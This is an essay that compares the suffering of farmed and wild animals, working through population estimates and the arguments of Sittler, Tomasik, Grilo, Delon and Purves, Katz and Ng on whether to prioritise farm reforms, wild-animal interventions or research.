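The table shows rough numbers of animals alive at any one time. The farmed figures come from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Most of the wild figures are Tomasik's, as Delon and Purves report them in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018). The figure for wild insects is Mogensen's estimate and includes only ants.

| Group | Farmed | Wild | Wild animals per farmed animal |
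|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 26 billion | 60 billion | About 2 |
| Mammals | 5 billion | 100 billion | About 20 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 0.4–4.7 billion | 2 trillion | More than 400 |
| Fish | 100–180 billion | 10 trillion | 56–100 |
| Insects | 68–86 billion | 10,000 trillion (ants only) | More than 100,000 |

Whether farms or the wild contain more suffering depends mostly on which animals can suffer, and how much. If we count only birds and mammals, there are about five wild animals for every farmed one, so farms would contain more suffering if the average farmed animal suffered more than five times as much per day as the average wild one. That is possible, since a caged hen spends about an hour a day in disabling pain and many more hours in milder pain. If we include the other vertebrates, there are between 60 and 100 wild animals for every farmed one, and the average farmed animal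 would have to suffer that many times as much. If we also include insects, farms could have the larger total only if insects suffer very little or not at all.

Estimates of wild populations are rough. *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* multiplies the area of each habitat by the number of birds per square kilometre (1,250 in tropical rainforest, 800 in other forests, and 450 in woodland, shrubland and grassland). It counts deserts and tundra as empty. The total is about 61 billion birds. It assumes there are 2.25 times as many mammals, or about 136 billion, a third more than Tomasik's figure. For reptiles, it uses a study of 25-square-metre plots in one rainforest, which found an average of about one reptile for every four plots. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which could change the ranking for birds and mammals but would matter much less for fish.

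The number of animals alive at one time is a better guide to total suffering than the number of deaths, because it reflects how much time animals have to suffer. Counting deaths makes the wild look even worse. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Humanitarian Assistance for Wild Animals* suggests that quadrillions of sentient infants of fast-breeding species may die over five years. But many of them live for only hours or days.

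### Sittler's challenge to vegetarians

In an essay for an Oxford prize in practical ethics, *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals*, Sittler addresses people who are vegetarian because they think farmed animals would be better off not existing. He argues:

1. Farmed animals, even free-range cows, have lives that are worse than not existing.
2. Wild animals' lives are probably worse than those of free-range cows.
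3. Wild animals greatly outnumber farmed ones.
4. So these vegetarians should give priority to reducing the number of wild animals.

For the second premise, Sittler points out that a free-range cow endures some confinement and an early, possibly painful death. A wild animal may endure cold winters and fear of predators, then starve or be eaten alive. Most wild animals also die very young. He suggests that vegetarians could support sterilising wild animals or even building large car parks, and that they might also have to eat more meat. He accepts that wild populations may be harder to reduce than farmed ones, but finds it implausible that they are more than a hundred times harder to reduce by the same proportion.

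The first premise is the easiest to reject. Many people refuse to eat chicken and eggs because of how farmers treat the birds, but think a cow on good pasture has a decent life. Charity Entrepreneurship's raters rated beef cows' lives close to neutral. People who hold this view can avoid the products of the worst farms without thinking that most wild animals would be better off not existing. To challenge them, Sittler would have to show that wild lives are as bad as a caged hen's, which is much harder. His argument also doesn't apply to people who are vegetarian because they believe animals have a right not to be killed.

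Sittler thinks wild suffering should probably take priority over farm suffering even if most wild lives are worth living. In that case, vegetarians would have no reason to reduce wild populations, but they could still vaccinate wild animals or fit elephants with dentures when their teeth wear out. Critics reply that an elephant that lives longer eats food that other animals need. Sittler answers that if competition is so fierce that helping one animal always harms another, most animals are probably barely surviving, which makes it more likely that their lives are bad.

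That doesn't quite follow. Predators might keep a deer population well below the number its food could support, so the survivors eat well. Protecting one deer could then lead a wolf to kill another, even though most adult deer live comfortably.

Sittler thinks the best immediate step is probably more research, because people know so little and because a campaign against wildlife could make the public less sympathetic to animals in general.

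### Farming as a way to reduce wild suffering

The suggestion that vegetarians might have to eat more meat comes from a debate about whether meat-eaters benefit animals. Some people argue that they do, because farmers would breed fewer animals if nobody ate them. In 2005 Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan replied that many farmed animals have lives that probably aren't worth living, and that farming also prevents many wild animals from existing. Raising livestock takes a lot of land, and fields hold far fewer wild animals than forests do.

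Matheny and Chan counted the missing wild animals against eating meat. But according to the offsetting argument, if those animals would have had bad lives, their absence is a benefit that might outweigh the suffering on the farm.

Its strength depends heavily on the kind of farm. Suppose a rancher clears a square kilometre of rainforest and puts 100 cattle on it. If the pasture holds as many wild birds as natural grassland, there will be 800 fewer birds and, at 2.25 mammals per bird, 1,800 fewer mammals. That is 26 fewer wild animals for each cow. If those animals' lives would have been bad and the cow's life is close to neutral, someone who only adds up suffering may have to approve of the ranch, at least once the clearing is over.

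Suppose growing feed for a chicken reared for meat takes 20 square metres of former grassland for a year, and the field has no wild birds or mammals. On average, the grassland would have supported about 11 days of wild bird and mammal life, while the chicken lives for about 42 days. The wild animals' days would therefore have to be about four times as bad as hers for the suffering to be equal. Counting only birds and mammals, the argument is much weaker for chicken than for beef, even though chickens suffer much more.

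The type of land matters too. In *Vegetarianism and Wild Animals*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says grazing by cows is more clearly beneficial than growing crops. He suspects that growing beans and nuts reduces wild suffering in the short run, but that growing grain may increase it, because grain fields produce a lot of plant matter for insects to eat. Most farm animals eat grain. So even someone who thinks insects have terrible lives can't assume that farming grain-fed chickens reduces insect numbers.

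### Soil animals

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about animals too small to see easily. In *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, Vasco Grilo estimates that animal farming affects these soil animals far more than it affects farmed animals. Nematodes are tiny worms, and springtails are small relatives of insects. Grilo's best guess is that the soil animals have bad lives. He infers that replacing plant-based foods, eggs or farmed fish with chicken or pork is generally beneficial, because producing meat takes more land.

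By his estimate, producing 100 grams of chicken adds about 2.9 days of farmed animals' lives. If the feed crops replace temperate grassland, it also removes about 6.2 million years of soil animals' lives, or nearly 800 million days for each day of farmed life added.

The comparison then depends on how much a nematode's day counts. One approach is to weight animals by their number of neurons raised to some power *e*:

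weight of a nematode relative to a chicken = (nematode's neurons / chicken's neurons)^*e*

The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, and a chicken has roughly 200 million. The table treats every soil animal as a nematode and assumes that each animal suffers equally badly relative to its capacity for suffering.

| Power *e* | Effect on soil animals divided by effect on chickens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 960,000 |
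| 1 | About 1,200 |
| 1.5 | About 1.5 |
| 2 | About 0.002 |

If suffering is proportional to the number of neurons, the effect on soil animals is over a thousand times as large as the effect on the chickens, though the expected effects are about equal if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that nematodes feel anything. If suffering is proportional to the square of that number, the effect on the chickens is about 500 times as large as the effect on soil animals. Nobody knows which exponent is right, or whether counting neurons is a sensible method at all.

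According to *Soil invertebrates*, a page that Grilo edited in April 2026, he has argued that effects on soil animals may determine whether a project increases or reduces total welfare, even if we count only ants and termites. The intensity of these animals' experiences is very uncertain, according to the page. Grilo now favours research into soil animals' welfare over trying to change how people use land.

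It is also hard to predict what will happen to the land. In Europe, many abandoned farm fields are turning into forest, so eating less meat might produce more forest rather than more grassland. In the tropics, ranchers may be clearing new forest. Each change could increase some groups of soil animals and reduce others.

### Whether such a side effect could excuse a farm

Suppose that Fred, who torments puppies so that he can enjoy chocolate, cleared a meadow to grow the puppies' food. At his trial, he presents good evidence that thousands of mice would otherwise have lived and died miserably there. Few people would think the charges should be dropped. The puppies still suffered for his chocolate, and having fewer mice in the meadow did not help them.

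Rights theorists such as Regan and Milburn can explain this reaction, because they don't think benefits to some animals can justify violating the rights of others. If some farming practices amount to torture, anyone who thinks torture is always wrong must reject those practices, no matter how many nematodes they prevent from existing.

The reply is weaker for people who think a large enough benefit can override a right. They might refuse to let one hen suffer to spare ten mice, but allow it to prevent a disaster. If soil animals suffer at all, there could be enough of them for their suffering to count as a disaster. So people with this moderate view can't rely on rights alone and must also question the estimates.

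Fred also didn't need to torment puppies to get rid of the mice, since he could have just cleared the meadow. Similarly, someone who wants fewer wild animals could support using land for timber, solar panels or biofuel crops. At most, the offsetting argument supports using land in ways that reduce wildlife, which doesn't require caging hens. But a shopper can't choose how companies use land, and buying meat may be her only way to increase how much they use, so she needs a different reason to reject the offset.

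One such reason is that nobody knows whether the average wild life is good or bad. Suppose that preventing certain wild lives does an amount of good *B* if those lives are bad, and an equal amount of harm if they are good. If *p* is the probability that they are bad, then:

expected benefit = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*B* = (2*p* − 1)*B*

The expected benefit is zero at a probability of 50 per cent and a tenth of *B* at 55 per cent. *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, also on Reducing Suffering, quotes Ng as saying it is more than 50 per cent likely that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life.

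Uncertainty about the sign therefore doesn't remove the offset for someone who always follows expected value. If *B* is 1,200 times the harm to the chickens, a tenth of it is still 120 times that harm. But multiplying that by a 1 in 1,000 chance that nematodes are sentient reduces it to about an eighth of the harm. If *p* is 45 per cent, the effect on soil animals becomes another reason against eating chicken. A small change in any of these guesses could reverse the advice, whereas the evidence that chickens suffer is strong. The sensible response is to study soil animals and, in the meantime, not to use them as a reason to buy chicken.

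### Destroying habitat on purpose

People who accept the offsetting argument seem to have an even stronger reason to destroy habitat directly. Tomasik (2016) accepts this conclusion in *Habitat loss, not preservation, generally reduces wild-animal suffering*. He argues that most wild animals born have more bad experiences than good ones, so people should generally encourage the loss of wildlife habitat.

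Johannsen objects that destroying habitat would mean intentionally killing animals whose lives are good. A defender could reply that the deaths are a side effect. Someone who paves a meadow to prevent future births doesn't need the present mice to die, and would be just as happy if they moved elsewhere and stopped breeding. Few people call it murder when a farmer ploughs a meadow, and by the same standard the farmer doesn't intend to kill the mice either.

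Johannsen can still object that a side effect needs a good enough justification. The mice that the bulldozer crushes might have had good lives ahead of them, and any claim that their deaths prevent something worse rests on a guess about mice that don't yet exist. His objection has less force against people who choose not to turn a car park back into a meadow, because that decision prevents future wild lives without killing anything.

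### Delon and Purves on why wild suffering is intractable

Delon and Purves agree that people have a reason to prevent wild animals' suffering. But they think, as most writers on the subject do, that an intervention is justified only if people are sufficiently confident that it won't make things worse. They argue that no large intervention can currently meet this condition.

Delon and Purves base this on how ecologists now understand ecosystems. An ecosystem can settle into several different states, and a disturbance can push it from one to another with little warning. The effect also depends on the ecosystem's history, so the same change could affect two similar forests differently. An ecosystem copes better with disturbance if several species do the same job, since the others can take over when one declines. Delon and Purves fear that interventions would remove some of this protection and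 make ecosystems even harder to predict.

One of Delon and Purves's examples is Johannsen's proposal to edit the genes of fast-breeding animals so that they have fewer young. In a study of wall lizards, only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. If lizards had fewer young, far fewer might die early. But large broods help a species recover after a drought or an epidemic, so lizards with small broods might die out, and the animals that eat them might starve. Johannsen suggests engineering plants that predators could eat. Delon and Purves reply that predators might keep hunting anyway, as well-fed cats do, and that the new plants could crowd out the ones that other animals need.

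Climate change makes prediction harder still, because it depends partly on what governments and companies do. An intervention would also inflict harm that people would otherwise only allow. If inflicting harm is worse than allowing it, the expected benefit must be much larger than the harm. Delon and Purves add that reforming or abolishing factory farming is more tractable and more likely to win public support.

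Their argument doesn't rule out helping on a small scale, since people can free a deer from a fence without upsetting an ecosystem. But Delon and Purves say such rescues hardly reduce the total suffering in the wild, and they suspect that the whole problem might remain unsolvable even with more research. They recommend building models to predict how interventions affect animals' well-being, and testing interventions gradually.

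This is a convincing case against releasing engineered lizards next year, but it also creates a problem for Delon and Purves's comparison with farming. If everyone stopped eating meat, people could abandon an enormous area of pasture and cropland, and wild animals would move in. By the same reasoning, nobody can tell whether that would increase or reduce wild suffering. Delon and Purves accept that their argument may undermine many other interventions in nature, and suggest that values such as ecosystem health could decide those cases.

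Reforms that leave land use roughly unchanged have less of this problem. Giving a hen a perch and a nest helps her and has little effect on forests. Other reforms fall in between. Slower-growing chickens suffer less but eat more before slaughter, so they need more land. Delon and Purves's argument therefore supports improving conditions on farms more clearly than it supports reducing the number of farms.

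### Katz's reply

Katz answers Delon and Purves in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) and in a thesis, *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (2025). He agrees that rescuing individual animals isn't enough. Wild animals suffer because they have more young than their habitat can support, resources are limited, and they compete with, eat and infect one another. Feeding stray cats, for example, lets more kittens survive until food runs short again. Neutering them makes the cats better off, because fewer compete for the same food.

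Katz also agrees that the results of large interventions are hard to predict. He adds that people wouldn't know how to judge the results, since they don't know which animals are sentient or how intensely each species suffers.

Katz then asks why this uncertainty should count against acting. One common answer is that past interference went badly. For example, settlers in New Zealand brought in stoats to control rabbits, and the stoats killed native birds. Like Sözmen, Katz replies that such projects never aimed to help animals, and he adds that nobody measured whether they increased suffering.

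Another answer is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Katz doubts that this is decisive when people have more reason to expect benefit than harm. He notes that many people accepted COVID lockdowns, although these were unprecedented and bound to hurt some people. The analogy is only partly helpful, because governments had better evidence about how infections spread than anyone has about the welfare of lizards.

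Katz thinks the best reason for caution is that some changes are impossible to undo. If a species dies out, people lose an option that they might later need to build an ecosystem where animals live well. He therefore subtracts an "irreversibility premium" from the expected benefit:

value of an intervention = expected welfare benefit − (risk of irreversible change × cost of lost options)

Suppose a vaccination campaign has an expected benefit of 100 units and a 1 per cent risk of a loss worth 2,000. Its value is 100 − 20 = 80, so it is worth doing. A plan to remove predators might have an expected benefit of 5,000 units but a 20 per cent risk of a loss worth 50,000. Its value is 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000. (These numbers are invented, and Katz says that real ones would have to be best guesses.)

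According to *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a Faunalytics summary, the published article also subtracts a penalty for disturbing ecosystems. Disturbed ecosystems tend to favour species that breed fast and die young, which may increase suffering. This penalty also counts against the offsetting argument, because clearing a forest could replace a few long-lived animals with many short-lived ones and is often hard to reverse.

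Katz recommends starting with interventions that have a large expected benefit and a small ecological risk:

- **Vaccinating animals against the worst diseases.** Candidates include rabies and chronic wasting disease, which can take 15 to 34 months to kill a deer.
- **Eliminating some parasites.** The larvae of warble flies burrow under the skin of deer and cattle, but the flies seem to play only a small part in the ecosystem.
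- **Working in cities.** Most city animals are adaptable species that also live elsewhere, so a mistake is less likely to cause an extinction.
- **Testing riskier methods in isolated places.** An island or a fenced reserve could show whether a method works before anyone tries it more widely.
- **Considering welfare when restoring land.** Managers could favour ecosystems with more long-lived animals.

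Vaccination has a good precedent. To protect people, health officials eliminated rabies from foxes in parts of Europe, with apparently mild ecological effects. But a fox that doesn't die of rabies will die of something else. If it later starves slowly, the vaccine may have extended its life without sparing it much suffering. Katz accepts that removing one cause of death may shift some of the suffering elsewhere, so he starts with the diseases that seem worst.

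Katz's reply refutes the broad claim that nobody can do anything worthwhile for wild animals on more than a tiny scale. A project can be worth funding even if it leaves nearly all wild suffering untouched, as Delon and Purves can still say these would, just as a vaccine against one childhood disease is worthwhile even if children die of others. But Katz doesn't show that a dollar spent vaccinating deer would do more good than a dollar spent helping hens.

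### Ng's reasons for starting with farms

Ng thinks wild animals probably suffer more than they enjoy life, yet he recommends concentrating on farms first. In *Utilitarianism generalized to include animals* (2016), he separates what would be ideal from what is likely to work soon. He believes equal welfare matters equally whatever the species, but thinks most people probably won't act on that belief for a long time.

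Some farm reforms, such as larger cages and a ban on cutting up live eels, would prevent a lot of suffering with very little sacrifice by people. Ng argues that advocates should pursue these reforms first and leave large interventions in the wild until science has advanced, societies are richer and people care more about animals. Farm reforms may help bring about that last change, since people who don't mind battery cages are unlikely to pay for the welfare of lizards.

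Ng was responding to seventeen commentaries, several by writers who wanted more attention for wild animals. Eze Paez thought Ng overestimated public resistance to helping them. Ng replied that he hoped Paez was right, but that Paez might be underestimating it. Faria argued that not knowing how to help wild animals is a reason to fund research rather than to prioritise farm animals. Ng agrees that research should start now, so he and Faria differ mainly about how much of today's money should go to each cause.

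Unlike Tomasik, Ng opposes destroying habitats, even though he suspects that most wild lives are bad. He hopes that people will one day be able to improve those lives, and he thinks that environmental destruction could threaten human survival. This position makes sense if future generations are likely to use their knowledge to help wild animals. If they never do, preserving habitats now would only prolong the suffering.

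Ng's strategy depends on what the next dollar can achieve, not on whether farms contain more total suffering than the wild. The next dollar's effect depends partly on how much others are already spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 3,000 people and $400 million are devoted to reducing the harms of factory farming. The money comes to less than half a cent for each farmed vertebrate alive, so many cheap improvements probably remain. Far fewer people work on wild animals' welfare, so a small research grant there could also achieve a lot.

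### The conflict with conservation

Conservationists are often allies of campaigners for farmed animals, but they may oppose campaigners for wild animals. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, explain that conservationists try to protect species and natural processes, including predation, hunger and competition, while someone who manages a forest mainly to reduce suffering would want less of all three.

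Many conservationists already care about individual animals. Some refuse to kill animals to protect a species, or prefer fertility control to poison. But this concern limits only what conservationists themselves do. A newer movement wants to reduce suffering whatever its cause, and to make that the main goal of managing ecosystems. It would have to question familiar practices such as breeding rare predators and returning them to the wild.

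In January 2026, for example, several groups began a large public consultation on bringing the lynx back to Scotland, according to *Understanding rewilding*. They might release about 20 animals at first, and the region could eventually support up to 250. A conservationist may see the return of a lost species and a healthier forest, but someone concerned about suffering also has to consider the deer that the lynxes would kill.

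Delon and Purves's argument gives the conservationists only partial support here. They say their objection to causing harm doesn't apply to people who oppose reintroducing predators, because releasing the animals would itself count as doing harm. Their point about uncertainty does apply, because lynxes might kill some deer that would otherwise have starved, so nobody knows whether total suffering would rise or fall.

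Sandler and Palmer report several objections to putting wild animals' welfare first. An ecosystem without predation or competition might be more like a large zoo. People who redesign it may be too confident that they know what is good for other species. And a forest may have scientific, cultural or historical value in addition to the welfare of its animals.

They also describe an apparent reductio. If most wild lives are bad, if nobody can improve them, and if welfare matters more than environmental values, it would be best to have fewer wild animals. The large decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then seem to be good news. Tomasik might accept that. Others can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the three claims, but not merely by pointing out that it is unpopular. Ng rejects the second claim, at least for the long run, and conservationists reject the third.

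Animal advocates and conservationists don't have to disagree about everything. Vaccinating foxes against rabies hardly threatens conservationists' aims, and advocates who begin with projects like this can learn a lot without making enemies. Campaigning for deforestation would alienate conservationists and probably much of the public, and the case for it would rest on a guess about whether wild lives are good.

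### Findings that would change the ranking

For now, charities have good reason to spend most of their campaigning money on farms, while spending much more on wild animal research than they do now. Campaigners know how to reduce a good deal of the suffering on farms and can check whether a reform has worked, although it isn't clear that farms contain more suffering than the wild.

Treating a common wild disease could take priority over helping farm animals if the treatment were cheap and effective. If four hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain, moving a hen from a conventional cage to an aviary spares her the equivalent of about 850 hours of disabling pain. Rabies causes up to two weeks (336 hours) of symptoms, so vaccinating a fox would prevent less pain than moving a hen, even if the fox were certain to catch the disease. The hens should therefore come first unless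 the vaccine costs much less per fox than the campaign costs per hen.

The comparison could come out differently for chronic wasting disease. Fifteen months is nearly 11,000 hours. If 30 per cent of a herd would catch the disease, and sick deer would be in disabling pain for 30 per cent of that time, an effective vaccine would prevent an average of nearly 1,000 hours of disabling pain per deer, more than the aviary prevents per hen. Researchers would need to find out how much pain the disease causes, how many deer would catch it, what a vaccine would cost, and how the deer it saved would eventually die.

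The comparison also depends on evidence about sentience. If fish larvae and insects feel nothing, there is far less suffering in the wild, and the case for research into their welfare is much weaker. If insects can suffer intensely, a small improvement that reached many of them could do more good than any reform for hens. Insect farms would also become more urgent, because farmers raise tens of billions of insects at a time and conditions on farms may be easier to change than conditions in the wild.

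Learning that most wild lives are bad would not by itself redirect funding, because people would still need a safe way to help. It would matter more for decisions about land, such as whether to restore a forest or bring back a predator. If most wild lives turned out to be good, the offsetting argument would fail. Meat production would then do further harm by displacing wild animals, as Matheny and Chan originally thought.
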